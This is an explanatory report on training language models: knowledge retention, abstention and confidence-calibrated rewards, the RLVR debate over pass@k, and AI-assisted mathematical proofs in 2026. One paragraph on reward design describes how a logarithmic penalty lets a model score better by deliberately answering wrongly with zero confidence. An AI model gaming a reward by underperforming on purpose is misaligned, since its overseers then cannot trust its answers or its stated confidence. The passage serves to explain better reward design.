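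Kaplan and colleagues offer a way to teach a model new facts while protecting its old knowledge. They save a copy of the model early in fine-tuning, then penalise the model for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. This cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Developers who want to teach only a style or format can also protect old knowledge by updating just the attention layers. With this method, the model learned 1% of the new facts instead of 95%, and kept 93% of its old ones instead of 78%. Both methods also reduced forgetting on a set of ordinary instructions, though the models were small and the tests asked for short answers.

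Another approach is to include examples of abstention. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced those answers with "I don't know". Out of every 100 test questions, the results at the best stopping point were:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

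The second model gave far fewer wrong answers than the first, but also fewer right ones. It scores lower on ordinary accuracy (36.3 against 43.0), but higher if each wrong answer loses a point (13.9 against −14.0). For reinforcement learning, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports that mixing in artificial math problems with no answer restored appropriate refusals.

A model can also state how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues at MIT, adds this to the reward. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the formula, a model that gives an answer with confidence q receives

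$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a 60% chance of being right, claiming certainty earns 0.20 on average, while claiming 60% earns 0.36. In general, the best policy is to state the true chance p, which earns p² on average, so the model also gains by making its answers more accurate.

A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it has no upper limit, so a deliberately wrong answer can score better than an honest attempt. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average about −0.31 if it reported its confidence honestly, but would earn 0 by deliberately writing a wrong answer with zero confidence. Under the squared penalty, the honest attempt would average 0.09 and the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0. With the squared penalty, Damani and colleagues report much better calibration and little loss of accuracy,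 including on unfamiliar kinds of question.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) finds that methods of this kind still leave models overconfident on unfamiliar questions and harm their reasoning performance. Its version also uses the model's confidence in its reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) separates two estimates. Before reasoning, the model should estimate its chance of solving the problem, which is 25% if it succeeds in two attempts out of eight. After reasoning, it should estimate the chance that the particular answer it reached is correct.

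SFT can prepare a model for such training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an SFT stage that teaches suitable confidence on both right and wrong responses, but teaches reasoning only from the right ones. Adding this stage before reinforcement learning reduced calibration error across 16 benchmarks at similar accuracy. Experts could similarly mark how far to trust a flawed argument, and the model could learn from that rating without being trained to copy the argument.

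All these rewards depend on the answer key being correct, so they can't calibrate a model against an expert's mistake. Asking several experts about each item would help with some errors. If three experts are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The model could also learn to report their disagreement, as in "most specialists would operate, but a substantial minority would not". The two raters who checked Uesato and colleagues' grade-school solutions often disagreed, which a single rater's labels would have hidden. But experts who learned from the same outdated textbook don't err independently, and their majority can be wrong as often as any one of them.

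## Do human methods limit what a model can discover?

Even an expert who makes no mistakes could hold a model back if better methods than hers exist. The standard example is the board game Go. DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo to imitate people, using 100,000 games by top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017), then had it play against itself and learn from the results. AlphaGo went on to beat a world champion.

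Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules, and it began by placing stones at random. As it played itself, its neural network learned to predict the winner of each game and the moves the program would choose after searching ahead. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion 100–0.

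The match alone doesn't show that learning from human games held the losing program back, because the two programs also differed in design. Silver and his team made a closer comparison by training the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught one played better. Training a network to imitate experts penalizes any move an expert wouldn't play, even a winning one. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard ideas in Go and also found new ones.

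Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods of search and learning overtake programs built on human knowledge as computing power grows. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in researchers' own understanding of the problem had helped only at first. The argument applies most clearly to hand-written knowledge like MYCIN's rules, because learning from human text is itself a general method that improves with more computing power. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton go further, arguing that imitating human data will not take AI much beyond what people know and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

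### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek similarly trained a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first, rewarding correct answers and a fixed format. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for leaving out human demonstrations. Copying people could stop a model from finding better ways to reason that no person uses, and people's solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

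On AIME 2024, the model's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7%. Its traces grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives without having been shown examples of how to do so.

The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore started with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. They also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. These are the scores before and after the changes:

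| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the conversational examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

DeepSeek attributes the early drop in reasoning to the small number of examples. Later training recovered the loss on AIME but not on the olympiad or the science questions. The final model also trained on writing and other general tasks, so the human-like style may not explain the lower scores on those two.

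DeepSeek removed human demonstrations from the last stage of R1-Zero's training, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model had already learned human methods. Its base model was trained on web pages and e-books containing a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of those pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. When given an equation with nested square roots, R1-Zero started by squaring both sides, the textbook first step.

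### Why language is harder than Go

A program that plays Go at random still gets useful feedback, because one side wins every game. A language model that picked tokens at random would almost never write a sentence, let alone a correct proof. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is why reinforcement learning on language has to start from a model trained on text. But this starting point could limit what the model can discover. When the model departs far from what it has learned, it usually produces nonsense and earns no reward, so training pushes it back towards familiar text.

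Feedback in Go is also quick and exact, because a computer can play millions of games and score each one by the rules. A doctor, however, may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked, and no program can decide whether a legal argument is sound. DeepSeek faced the same limit and used human-made training examples for tasks without a reliable automatic check. Expert solutions can also help where RLVR has no successes to learn from, as DAIL's gains on previously unsolved AIME problems suggest.

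### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

If RLVR only makes a model better at using what it learned from human text, the model won't discover new methods as AlphaGo Zero did. Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR adds new abilities by comparing models' pass@k before and after training, at large values of k. They reasoned that if it does, the trained model should solve problems that the base model cannot solve in hundreds of attempts.

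To estimate pass@k for a problem, they sample n solutions, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n include at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With two correct solutions among ten, for instance, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

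| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's chance of solving a new problem in one attempt. But with 256 attempts per problem, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than before. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and in programming and visual problems. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems with up to 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23.

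Lucky guesses may inflate the AIME figures. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could guess, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems it had solved. They could judge six of these problems for the base model, and five had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

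Their checking wasn't perfect, though. They print two of the base model's solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model works out how many of 900 townspeople own all four items on a list. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. Some of the base model's apparent range may therefore be luck. The programming results are more secure, because code that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. On one group of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

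Yue and colleagues also report that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, so RLVR did not seem to have produced a new way of reasoning. They measured this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces did better than its base model at every value of k. A stronger teacher can apparently add something that RLVR alone did not, though DeepSeek-R1 itself gained much of its skill through reinforcement learning.

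This narrowing doesn't always happen. In the same experiments, a different algorithm, Reinforce++, raised pass@256 by about half a point on all three groups of problems. Yue and colleagues stopped their runs after 450 steps and left open whether longer training would beat the base model. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports that it does. NVIDIA's researchers trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks, periodically resetting the reference copy that limits how far the model drifts. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

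*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers an explanation for both results. Training too long on problems a model can already solve lowers pass@256, which can hide gains on harder ones. The study followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that RLVR made some of them solvable. Chance could account for some of this change. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Even without training, it would then have about a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 attempts. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

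The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can solve new problems just by getting better at steps it already knows. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it will succeed about once in eight. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach.

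Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a small model, OLMo-2-1B, through RLVR on grade-school problems. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that the model only learned to use its existing knowledge better, because it could solve nearly all the problems before training and its internal signals of a reasoning mistake hardly changed. But another reader could take the rise in pass@256 as evidence of new ability.

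Only one of these results involves material from human experts. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used reinforcement learning on expert discussions, and three of the four trained models kept a clear lead over their base versions up to 16 attempts. Yue and colleagues usually saw base models catch up only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so 16 attempts are too few to tell whether the lead would last.

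*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a partial consensus that RLVR mostly improves selection when the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. This fits the evidence so far, including Song and colleagues' finding that trained models mostly kept their base models' mixtures of strategies. Human material has a role in this view, because what a model learned from people largely determines where that edge is.

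### Results on open mathematical problems

Competition problems have known solutions, so a model that solves one hasn't discovered anything new. Research problems are a better test, but early claims about them were unreliable. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that the person who maintains the problem list had missed.

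The 2026 results are much more substantial. In May, OpenAI shared a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture by an unreleased model. It followed in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model had solved problems that people hadn't, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent human papers without citing them properly.

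On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, again from an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it failed on most of them. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, an OpenAI spokesperson said nearly all of the results came from one AI agent given one instruction, sometimes after several attempts. If so, no expert guided the model through each proof.

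Many of the proofs still need checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had ruined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. About 42% of the main results have a computer-checkable proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

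A Lean proof establishes only the statement in the Lean file. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and a Lean proof. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. So a mathematician who studied the paper would be reading a proof that the computer hadn't checked.

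The most thoroughly checked result is a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November after working with the company's model Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified both the statement and the proof within about a day.

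This also settles one of OpenAI's October claims. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker form of the hypothesis, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The full hypothesis puts every zero in the relevant region at a real part of exactly 1/2, so the weaker statement must be true, though OpenAI's argument for it could still be wrong.

### What the proofs owe to human methods

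These results rule out the strongest worry, that a model trained on human work can never go beyond what people have done, but they don't show that it had to abandon human methods to do so. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He steered the research towards this approach but credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian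 summary of a *Financial Times* article.

OpenAI's manuscripts also draw on human work. In one analysis reported by Toyo Keizai, the most-cited researcher was Osamu Fujino of Kyoto University, with 120 citations across 37 of the papers. Citations show which mathematics the model used, but not how it learned to use it. It could have trained on experts' worked solutions, on other models' proofs, or mainly on its own attempts.

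Nobody outside the companies can tell whether human demonstrations helped these models, held them back or made no difference, because neither company has published how it trained its model. OpenAI hasn't named the model behind the October results or released the prompts, and Alpöge didn't say which version of Claude he used. A fair test would be to train two copies of one base model with the same computing power, give expert solutions to only one, and then try both on the same open problems. It would also have to count the failures. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model couldn't solve.

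The new proofs, like R1-Zero's traces, are hard for people to understand. Alpöge released only the Lean code because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he says he isn't yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. OpenAI says its future releases will have better explanations and citations. Training on human mathematical writing could help with that, whether or not it helps a model find the proofs.
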